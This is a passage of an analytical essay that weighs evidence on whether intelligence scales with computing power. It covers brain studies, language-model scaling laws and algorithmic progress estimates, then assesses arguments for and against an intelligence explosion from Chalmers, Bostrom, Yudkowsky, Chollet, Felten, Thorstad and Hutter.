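The ARC-AGI-3 results can't show how much a general model's ability depends on training compute, but other evidence comes closer. Thousands of people have had a brain scan and taken an intelligence test, and outside researchers have estimated the training compute of enough AI models to compare it with scores on dozens of benchmarks.

### Brain volume and test scores

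Nobody can measure a living person's brain in operations per second. Brain volume is a rough substitute, assuming that a larger brain holds more neurons and can therefore process more information. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants. They found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also tried many other ways of choosing and combining the studies, which gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in one British sample of 18,426 people.

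A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 3.6 points (0.24 × 15) above average. Of two people chosen at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher IQ about 58% of the time.

If intelligence were capacity, and volume measured capacity accurately, the correlation would be close to 1. Measurement error can't explain the gap, since brain scans and IQ tests are both fairly reliable. A defender of the identity claim can reply, with good reason, that volume is a poor measure of capacity, since men and women differ substantially in average brain size but little or not at all in average intelligence. But if so, the positive correlation is not evidence for the identity claim either.

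A weak correlation also doesn't prove that capacity has a weak effect, because human brains are all roughly the same size. Suppose one standard deviation is about 10% of brain volume, and that the extra volume itself causes the 3.6 points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 87 points at that rate. This calculation illustrates how little we can infer about very large increases from a correlation among people. It is not a prediction, because no real brain is anywhere near that size.

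### Neurons in other animals

The number of neurons varies much more between species than between people. Humans have about 86 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, while *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* gives 257 billion for the African elephant. If the total number of neurons determined intelligence, elephants would be far more intelligent than people. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Ranking species by only the neurons in the cerebral cortex looks more plausible.

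| Animal | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| Human | 16 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | 8 to 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 8 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | About 3 billion |
| Macaque and baboon | 1 to 3 billion |

The figures for other animals come from *The elephant brain in numbers* and *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. The whale paper calls the number of neurons in the pallium, which includes the cortex, the strongest known anatomical correlate of cognitive ability in vertebrates.

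In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) consider neuron counts too noisy to predict what an animal can do. Very few studies have compared measured counts with measured abilities. Body mass also accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, so a large animal may use some of its neurons to manage its body. In experiments within species, researchers found a benefit from extra neurons in guppies bred for different brain sizes but not in laboratory mice.

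Even the neuron counts are uncertain. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) reported that pilot whales have more neurons than humans in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. Caspar and colleagues had used such counts to argue that more neurons need not mean more intelligence. They withdrew the argument after the minke whale study suggested that earlier counts for whales were much too high.

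### Whether faster brains are more intelligent

Mental speed is a closer counterpart to a computer's speed. *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability* describes a meta-analysis of 172 studies in which response time had an average correlation of −0.24 with cognitive ability, meaning that more able people tended to respond faster. The link is stronger for harder tasks. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* cites correlations from −0.22, when people only react to a signal, to −0.4, when they choose among eight responses.

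Response time includes the time taken to see the signal, decide and press the key. *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (Schubert and Frischkorn, 2020) reviews studies that separate these steps with a mathematical model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for one of two answers. The speed of gathering evidence correlated with intelligence at 0.60 to 0.90 in several studies, but more intelligent people were no faster at seeing the signal or pressing the key. If their brains simply ran at a higher clock rate, we would expect them to be faster at these steps too. People may also reach the threshold sooner because they pick out better evidence, much as a chess program with a better evaluation needs to examine fewer positions.

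In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tested whether faster processing raises intelligence by giving participants nicotine through the skin in a double-blind experiment. Nicotine shortened reaction times in a memory task but did not change intelligence test scores. Schubert and colleagues suggest that brain structure affects both speed and intelligence, which would explain why the two are correlated. But a drug's brief effect can't rule out a benefit from being faster throughout childhood. Schubert and Frischkorn cite long-term studies of children in which better nerve connections preceded gains in speed, then in working memory, and finally in reasoning.

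### Scaling laws for language models

With AI models, researchers can change the amount of computation directly. During its main training, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of training compute, provided the model is a suitable size and has enough text:

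L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would therefore fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute and to 2.38 with a hundred times. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token, e^(−L), would rise from 5.0% to 6.9% and then to 9.2%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind separated the size of the model from the amount of text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their formula is

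L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 represents the part of language that no model can predict. They concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. To test this, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

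| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the formula | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 60% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 67.5% |

Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly equal training compute but differed clearly in ability. The loss formula also implies that extra compute cannot fully replace data. Even an infinitely large model trained once on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of about 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

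Loss is an imperfect guide to useful ability. It averages over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular task, and small improvements can compound when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, it completes the task in 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Loss may therefore fall smoothly for years with no visible progress on a task before performance rises rapidly. Developers also train models further after the prediction stage, for example to reason before answering, and this can add abilities that the original loss doesn't measure.

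### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, makes the best historical argument for the importance of computation. Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This usually helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and other researchers overtook them with search or learning on much larger computers. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that learned from recordings.

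Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper while a researcher's knowledge of a problem grows slowly. Over a long enough period, a method that can use a thousand times as much computation will beat one that cannot. His lesson is about "general methods that leverage computation", which implies that the choice of method matters and computation alone is not enough. In Go, for example, faster machines helped little until programmers had Monte Carlo tree search and self-play.

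The essay also leaves out projects that used a lot of computation and failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often a large increase in computation works. Language models are a mixed case, as Sutton acknowledged in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also absorb human knowledge from text.

### A common factor in AI benchmarks

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI abilities go together closely enough for a single score to mean much. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how well such a score works, using 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model one ability, A, and each benchmark a difficulty, d, and a slope, s, and looked for the values that best fit

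score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − d)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 (ability 1.60) would score 12%, GPT-4.5 (2.09) 49% and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort (2.65) 90%. Epoch AI publishes regularly updated results from this method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different scale.

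A single number predicts much of a model's performance. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. The number also correlated closely with the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long people need for the same task. But several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Greg Burnham of Epoch analysed nearly the same data and found a second factor, which he named "Claudiness", for models that are good at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

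AI benchmark scores thus have something like the general factor in human test results, at least among models of this kind. However, the scores would rise together even if the underlying abilities were separate, because developers use similar methods and overlapping data, and newer models usually have more compute and better training of every sort. Ho and colleagues also note that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and leave out much economically useful work. Including specialised systems such as AlphaZero or Waymo's software would weaken the common factor.

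### What tenfold compute buys

To relate ability to training compute, Ho and colleagues used

A = k × ln C + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b represents the quality of the methods and data. To avoid crediting compute with gains from better methods, as the chess regression probably did, Ho and colleagues estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each containing four models of different sizes made in the same way. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, to a model's ability. The ability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 a year, so a tenfold increase is worth roughly eight months of progress.

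This relationship is logarithmic, like the one Altman described between intelligence and resources, but it has a unit and a measured slope. The measurement is rough. The slope was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show that ability can rise considerably without more training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. At the average slope, and with the methods unchanged, the increase in ability from 2.09 to 2.65 would have required e^(0.56/0.168), or 28 times as much training compute. But Epoch concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, because training a smaller model to reason had become a better use of money and time than building another very large one. OpenAI did not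 publish either model's training compute, so Epoch's conclusion is an informed estimate.

GPT-5 at high effort also uses extra inference compute, so part of its lead comes from computation after training rather than from better methods. Epoch expected the decrease to be temporary because developers would soon want to apply the new training on a larger scale.

### How fast the required compute falls

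Researchers usually measure improvement in methods by how much the training compute needed for a given ability falls each year. For the leading models, Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. With compute held constant, better methods would raise ability by about 0.3 a year, a little over half of the actual rise of 0.55.

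Other estimates are lower. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper that Ho also worked on, found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

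The difference between three and six compounds quickly. Suppose training a model takes 10^25 operations, which occupies a data centre for 90 days.

| Years later | Compute for the same ability, threefold yearly gain | Compute for the same ability, sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

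After three years of threefold yearly gains, the same data centre could train an equally able model in 3.3 days (90/27) instead of 90. With sixfold yearly gains, it could do so in about ten hours (90/216 of a day). Ho and colleagues' full range, however, runs from no gain to 50-fold a year, and at 50-fold the training would take about a minute. The data therefore give firmer support to the conclusion that methods have greatly improved than to any particular rate of improvement.

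These estimates also count better training data as an improvement in methods, so it raises b even though it is not purely an algorithmic improvement. A developer can have a large model write examples for a smaller one, so part of the computation goes into producing the data. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out models trained to copy larger ones, but companies do not always disclose how they produced their data.

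### Gains that appear only at large scale

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding results from other studies brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

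Suppose, for example, that two methods are equally good in a small experiment, and that the new one's advantage grows as the 0.2 power of compute. At ten times the experiment's compute, the old method needs about 1.6 times as much compute as the new one to match it. At a million times, it needs about 16 times as much, and at ten billion times, it needs 100 times as much. A laboratory with only small computers might hardly notice the improvement.

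If many gains depend on scale like this, there is no single answer to how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms, just as there is no answer to how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to test whether their yearly rate depends on scale. The low figure for matching GPT-2 is what we would expect if small models had gained less, although it measures loss rather than benchmark scores.

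The objection implies that compute matters more than the efficiency estimates suggest, because a developer may need large computers both to discover a better method and to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. But the objection does not support the claim that compute is enough by itself, because an LSTM would waste most of a huge computer's processing power.

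### Which claim survives

Intelligence is not the same as processing power in general models, just as it wasn't in games, since Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same training compute and GPT-5 probably outperformed GPT-4.5 with less. Nor does any of this research identify an amount of compute above which general ability appears regardless of data and method. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that adding compute without more data can improve performance only up to a limit.

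Among models made in the same way, ability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. The slope varies between families of models, and a new method can change the ability reached at every level of compute. A company that knows the slope for its own models can therefore predict what a larger version of its current model will score, but it cannot use that slope to predict the score of a competitor's model built another way.

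All the evidence best fits the view that computing power is one input among several. For language models, we can now roughly estimate how far better methods can make up for less compute. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a developer with a sixth of a rival's compute can match the rival's present model in about a year. If they become three times as efficient each year, it takes about 20 months. This works only while methods keep improving, and only if the smaller developer's computers are large enough to benefit from them.

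## The objection that the explosion's premise is unfounded

If computing power is only one input among several, more chips alone cannot give a machine unlimited intelligence. Some critics dismiss the intelligence explosion for this reason alone. More careful critics instead dispute the premise that a more intelligent machine would be correspondingly better at designing machines.

### The premise as its defenders state it

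In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers put Good's argument into a stricter form. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI+.
2. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
3. Therefore, there will be AI++.

The second step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence, or in some kinds of it, "always lead to proportionate increases" in a system's ability to design other intelligent systems. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Chalmers's more exact 2012 version, which says that within a suitable class of systems, raising a designer's intelligence by δ raises the intelligence of what it can design by δ.

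If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 14,000, after 100 generations. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail: a 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers distinguishes intelligence from processing power. He assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so a machine that only gets faster does not become more intelligent. He also thought software was the main obstacle to AI and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive.

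He does combine the two in one example, where each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations and almost four years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. The next ten generations take less than a day and a half. The growth in speed determines the schedule, but the growth in intelligence depends entirely on the proportionality thesis, without which the machines would only do the same work sooner.

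### Chollet on circumstances, talent and science

Chollet attacked the idea in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes it at length. Chollet makes three separate arguments, one of them about the circumstances in which intelligence develops.

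1. Every intelligence is specialised for a particular body, environment, culture and set of problems.
2. A machine that redesigns its own brain does not change these.
3. So it cannot make itself arbitrarily more intelligent by redesigning its brain.

Chollet doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days on the sea floor. He also cites children who grew up in the wild and could no longer learn language. He writes that improving only the brain is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting more goods.

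Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience, but replies that this doesn't show how much. He compares ways of predicting a biased coin. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 works only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession works for a coin with any bias, because it estimates the probability of heads from the flips so far, as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails alternated. Humans are also more general than octopuses, as they have walked on the Moon despite not having evolved to live there.

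This is a good answer to the claim that all intelligence is narrow, and general models' success at unfamiliar games has since made that claim harder to defend. But Yudkowsky's favourite example, AlphaGo Zero's three days of self-play, comes from a game in which a computer can generate unlimited accurate experience. Autonomous driving shows that experience can take years to gather when it has to come from the real world, so Chollet may still be right that the need to gather it would slow a machine down.

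His argument from talent is about what the most intelligent people achieve.

1. If the brain were the main limit on what a person can do, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power over the world.
2. They do not.
3. So a machine with a superhuman brain would not gain such power either.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his blog post *Quickies* (2017), answers the second premise by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals great influence, and mentions the sad story of the child prodigy William James Sidis. But he thinks that simulating a larger population of average people at higher speed would make science advance faster.

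Yudkowsky replies that people differ too little for the comparison to be informative. Sexual reproduction keeps mixing genes, so a complex ability that needs ten parts, each present in half the population, would come together in only one person in 1,024. Natural selection can hardly build such an ability, so Einstein's brain must have had nearly the same design as everyone else's. Species differ much more, so we can't infer from the limits of the most intelligent chimpanzee that humans can't build rockets.

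Chollet answers that a clever human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". Humans needed thousands of years of accumulated culture before they could build rockets. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore shows that a better brain can make an enormous difference, but not that it does so quickly. An AI system, however, can start with much of that culture in its training data.

The last argument treats science as an existing example of self-improvement.

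1. Science improves itself, because discoveries provide tools for making more discoveries.
2. It has still progressed only linearly, although the effort devoted to it has grown greatly.
3. Self-improving AI would meet similar obstacles, so it would progress linearly too.

As evidence that scientific progress is not exponential, Chollet says that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the half-century before. He had already rejected exponential progress in a 2012 essay, *The Singularity is not coming*. In an interview titled *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but expects that improving one part of a system will make another part the bottleneck.

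Barak disagrees with the second premise. He thinks science has accelerated because better tools, such as computer simulations, help scientists make further tools. Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy. But economic output measures the value of goods and services rather than knowledge, and nobody has a unit of scientific progress that would give "linear" a clear meaning.

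Yudkowsky largely agrees with Chollet that science has slowed in recent decades, but they disagree about the cause. Yudkowsky blames bureaucracy and the limits of human brains, which can't copy knowledge to one another. If he is right, AIs doing research could avoid much of the slowdown. But if science has slowed because the easy discoveries are gone, AIs would face the same difficulty as people.

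Aaronson finds some of Chollet's criticisms valuable but says they come nowhere near proving an intelligence explosion impossible. That seems right, because Chollet's essay gives reasons why self-improvement might be slow but no limit on how fast it could be.

### Felten's equation

Felten set out his doubts in January 2018 in a series of posts for Princeton CITP, a technology policy research centre. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he points out that exponential growth need not be explosive. A savings account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. His main argument uses the history of computer chess.

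1. In chess, exponential growth in computing capacity and algorithm performance brought only linear growth in Elo ratings.
2. Designing machines may be similar, so that exponential growth in a designer's intelligence brings only linear growth in its performance as a designer.
3. In that case, machine intelligence will grow only slightly faster than linearly.

If I is the intelligence of the machines doing the design work, their design performance is proportional to the logarithm of I. Felten assumes that this performance determines how fast I rises:

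dI/dt = c × ln I

where c is a constant. To find out how I grows, we can rearrange the equation as dt = dI/(c × ln I) and add up the time needed for each small increase. For large I, the total time T is approximately I/(c × ln I), so I ≈ cT × ln I. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, I is proportional to T, which means that ln I is close to ln T when T is very large. With c = 1, this gives Felten's result:

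I ≈ T × ln T

| Time T | T × ln T | Exponential growth at 1% per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 461 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 6,908 | 22,026 |
| 10,000 | 92,103 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

The derivation is correct, but readers objected to the scale. In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten concedes that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one. He defines ExpElo as the exponential of the Elo rating. Both ratings predict the same results, but progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in ExpElo.

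The same rescaling changes his own result. If machine intelligence grows as T × ln T on one scale, it grows as e^(T × ln T), or T^T, on the exponentiated scale. At T = 10 the two values are 23 and 10 billion. At T = 20 they are 60 and about 10^26. The machines are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve alone whether there has been an explosion.

Felten defends Elo as the natural scale because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. These facts make Elo convenient for comparing human chess players, but they give no reason to think that equal Elo steps correspond to equal steps in the ability to design AI. One reader, Sami Liedes, argued that only the order of the players is real and every numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably true of chess, but other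 tasks have natural measures, such as the percentage of images a program misidentifies.

Felten's equation also contains an assumption that chess can't test, because chess programs don't design their successors. It treats design performance as adding a certain *amount* of intelligence each year. AI researchers more often measure their progress in multiples, such as a method that needs only a third of the compute. If design performance determined the *percentage* gain instead, the equation would be

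dI/dt = c × I × ln I

Its solution grows faster than any exponential. With c = 0.1 per year and a starting value of 2.7, intelligence reaches about 460 million after 30 years, compared with about 7 under Felten's equation. In both versions, design performance rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Diminishing returns of the kind seen in chess can therefore occur with or without an explosion.

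Another reason to doubt that machine design resembles chess is that perfect play sets a maximum chess rating, while nobody has found a comparable limit for machine design. Felten notes the chess limit, citing research by Ken Regan that puts it at about 3600, and he expected progress in chess to level off within a few years. He finds it very plausible that design behaves like chess, but says we can't know for sure.

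*Singularity Skepticism 4* applies its preferred measure, error rates. Suppose people make mistakes in 10% of cases and the AI's error rate halves every year. The AI brings no benefit until its error rate falls below 10%. Half of the possible benefit arrives over the next year, and another quarter the year after. On a long timescale, the AI's value appears to jump once and then stay almost flat.

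This is a good model of a single decision, such as recognising a face. But designing AI requires long chains of decisions, in which small improvements compound. Halving a low error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a machine can complete without a mistake, so greater accuracy can let it finish longer tasks even after the gains have stopped mattering for a single decision. Felten accepts that a better solution to one task may help with others, but thinks this falls far short of establishing an explosion.

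### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Chollet argued that an explosion was impossible. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more modest claim about the evidence.

1. The singularity hypothesis requires growth in machine intelligence to accelerate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.
2. There are several reasons to expect that growth to slow down first.
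3. The leading arguments for the hypothesis are too weak to overcome those reasons.
4. So we should not place much confidence in it.

Thorstad's first reason is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Even exponential growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand, and most defenders have much faster growth in mind. A period of rapid growth also doesn't prove that the growth will last. He mentions a 1960 model that extrapolated population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

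However, growth has accelerated before, which makes acceleration less extraordinary. In a comment on Felten's first post, Paul Christiano noted that the world's population once grew by 0.001% a year, and later by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. He expects such growth to stop somewhere and asks how much room is left before it does. Thorstad's example still shows why nobody should extrapolate acceleration without limit. But his standard of proof applies to claims of growth by orders of magnitude, and a claim that AI will speed up AI research fivefold for a few years would need much less evidence.

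Next, Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. AI researchers would face the same difficulty in finding new ideas.

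This is probably the most serious of the five reasons, but Moore's law also provides the best reply to it. At one doubling every two years, computing capacity rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while the effort required rose only eighteenfold. The number and speed of human researchers did not grow in proportion to the power of the chips they designed. Yudkowsky argues that if the researchers had been running on those chips, progress should have accelerated. He assumes that more computing capacity would have provided useful research work, which requires AI that can do the research.

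Thorstad's third reason is that any process can run only as fast as its bottlenecks allow. If nine tenths of a program's work can be made faster and the rest cannot, the whole program can never run more than ten times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Yudkowsky's own guesses allow for bottlenecks. He suggests that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast while the outside world kept its usual speed, progress might be 50 times as fast. By the formula, about 2% of the work would stay at its old speed. He adds that intelligent agents look for ways around a bottleneck, so the share that stays slow can shrink. Nobody knows how far it could shrink in AI research, where large experiments occupy computers for weeks. But even if it didn't shrink at all, a fiftyfold acceleration would be dramatic.

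Physical limits are the fourth reason. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are harder to keep cool, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky replies that a limit is not reassuring if it is far above the human level. He calculates that each operation in a neuron gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires, so computers could in principle go well beyond the brain. Thorstad's point works better as an objection to the explosion's speed, because building factories and power stations takes time even if there is plenty of room for improvement.

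Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the capacity behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase. Anyone who thinks intelligence is proportional to hardware must say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent and explain what that means. He also cites Thompson and colleagues' finding that performance in chess and other fields rose linearly while computing power rose exponentially.

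This is a strong objection to the claim that intelligence is the same as processing power but, like Felten's argument, it depends on how intelligence is measured. A machine could score only slightly higher on an intelligence test and still do several times as much useful research. The objection would be decisive only if small gains in measured ability also meant small gains in research.

### The cases made by Chalmers and Bostrom

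Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who designed the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important. A relatively small difference between them seems to have led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability.

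Chalmers could state the thesis in terms of design ability alone. Thorstad answers that Turing's machines may have had no design ability, and that the difference between Turing and an average person was not obviously small. Companies now use AI systems for part of the work on their successors, so machines now have some design ability. But this doesn't show that an improvement in one machine's design ability leads to an equal improvement in the next machine's. Thorstad is right about Chalmers's evidence for proportionality.

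Bostrom's argument, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, starts from the formula

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work, and recalcitrance is the amount of such work needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose a machine does its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = kI and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, then dI/dt = kI², and the solution is

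I(t) = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t)

where I₀ is the starting value. This becomes infinite at time 1/(kI₀). The whole difference comes from the assumption about recalcitrance, which makes Bostrom's reasons for it important.

Thorstad finds three of these reasons plausible but insufficient. Developers could simplify a computer simulation of a brain once they had built one, give a machine more knowledge, or run it on more hardware. Each would bring some quick gains, but Bostrom gives no reason to expect them to continue through many rounds. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, or that a machine might reach a level where its general reasoning takes over the work of improving it. Thorstad says these two suggestions only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

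Bostrom also relies on history. He supposes that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant design effort, as Moore's law and better software would suggest. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant and that hardware capacity is not intelligence. The first correction makes little difference, because effort rose eighteenfold while capacity rose three-million-fold, so the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity still fell enormously. The second correction matters more, because that fall does not show that intelligence became easier to improve. The complaint about confusing intelligence with processing power is therefore justified for this part of Bostrom's case.

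### Upper bounds and faster minds

Hutter considers another reason why intelligence might not explode.

1. Universal intelligence has a maximum, the score of the ideal agent AIXI.
2. A quantity with a maximum cannot grow without limit.
3. So intelligence cannot explode.

Hutter imagines a world in which the only activity is tic-tac-toe. Its inhabitants would soon learn to play perfectly, and faster computers could not improve their play. He answers that the real world is much richer, and that what matters is how far humans are below the maximum. He sees no good argument that they are close to it, though he can't rule it out. Even near the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which agent wins a competition. An upper bound rules out infinite intelligence, but Good's argument never required intelligence to be infinite.

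Hutter also thinks an explosion on a fixed amount of hardware is implausible, even with better algorithms. Chess programs have improved enormously, even when run on old computers, but people made those improvements over decades. If he is right, an explosion would require more or faster computers as well as better programs, so it would depend partly on how quickly factories can supply the computers.

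His distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion matters for the critics' argument. Faster machines might produce research sooner, but only with ideas that slower machines could have produced eventually. More machines do not guarantee better ideas either. Yudkowsky mentions the game in which Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. But a company that does ten years of ordinary research in one year has still accelerated, even if its researchers are no more intelligent.

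### The return on reinvested work

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky replaces the question of what intelligence is with the question of how much further improvement becomes possible once a machine has used its abilities to improve itself. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. Reinvestment here includes any way of using thought to improve thinking, such as designing faster chips, writing better algorithms and earning money to rent more computers.

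He explains it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that splits an atom releases further neutrons, and k is the average number that go on to split another atom. For AI, k would be the size of the next improvement that an improvement of 1 makes possible. The total from a first improvement of 1 is then 1 + k + k² and so on. This total never exceeds 2 if k is 0.5 or 10 if k is 0.9, but it grows without limit if k is 1 or more.

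The time between rounds matters as much as k. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and took two minutes to double its output, because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. If every neutron had appeared without delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The analogy has limits, and Yudkowsky says he does not intend it as an argument. But AI development also has both fast and slow steps. A developer can change a program in an afternoon, while a chip factory takes years to build.

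Yudkowsky describes the argument that Felten would later make, calling it an "intelligence fizzle". If w units of work return only log w, a machine that starts with 1,000 units gains 6.908. Reinvesting this gain raises the return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Against this, he points out that humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees but achieve far more than four times as much, and that later stages of human evolution did not take exponentially longer than earlier ones.

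The evidence from evolution is weak, and Yudkowsky himself calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection, which rewards survival and reproduction, is a poor model of a company's research department. His more useful conclusion is that different processes have shown very different returns, so nobody can settle the question by picking the historical curve they prefer. Researchers have to find out what determines the return in AI development.

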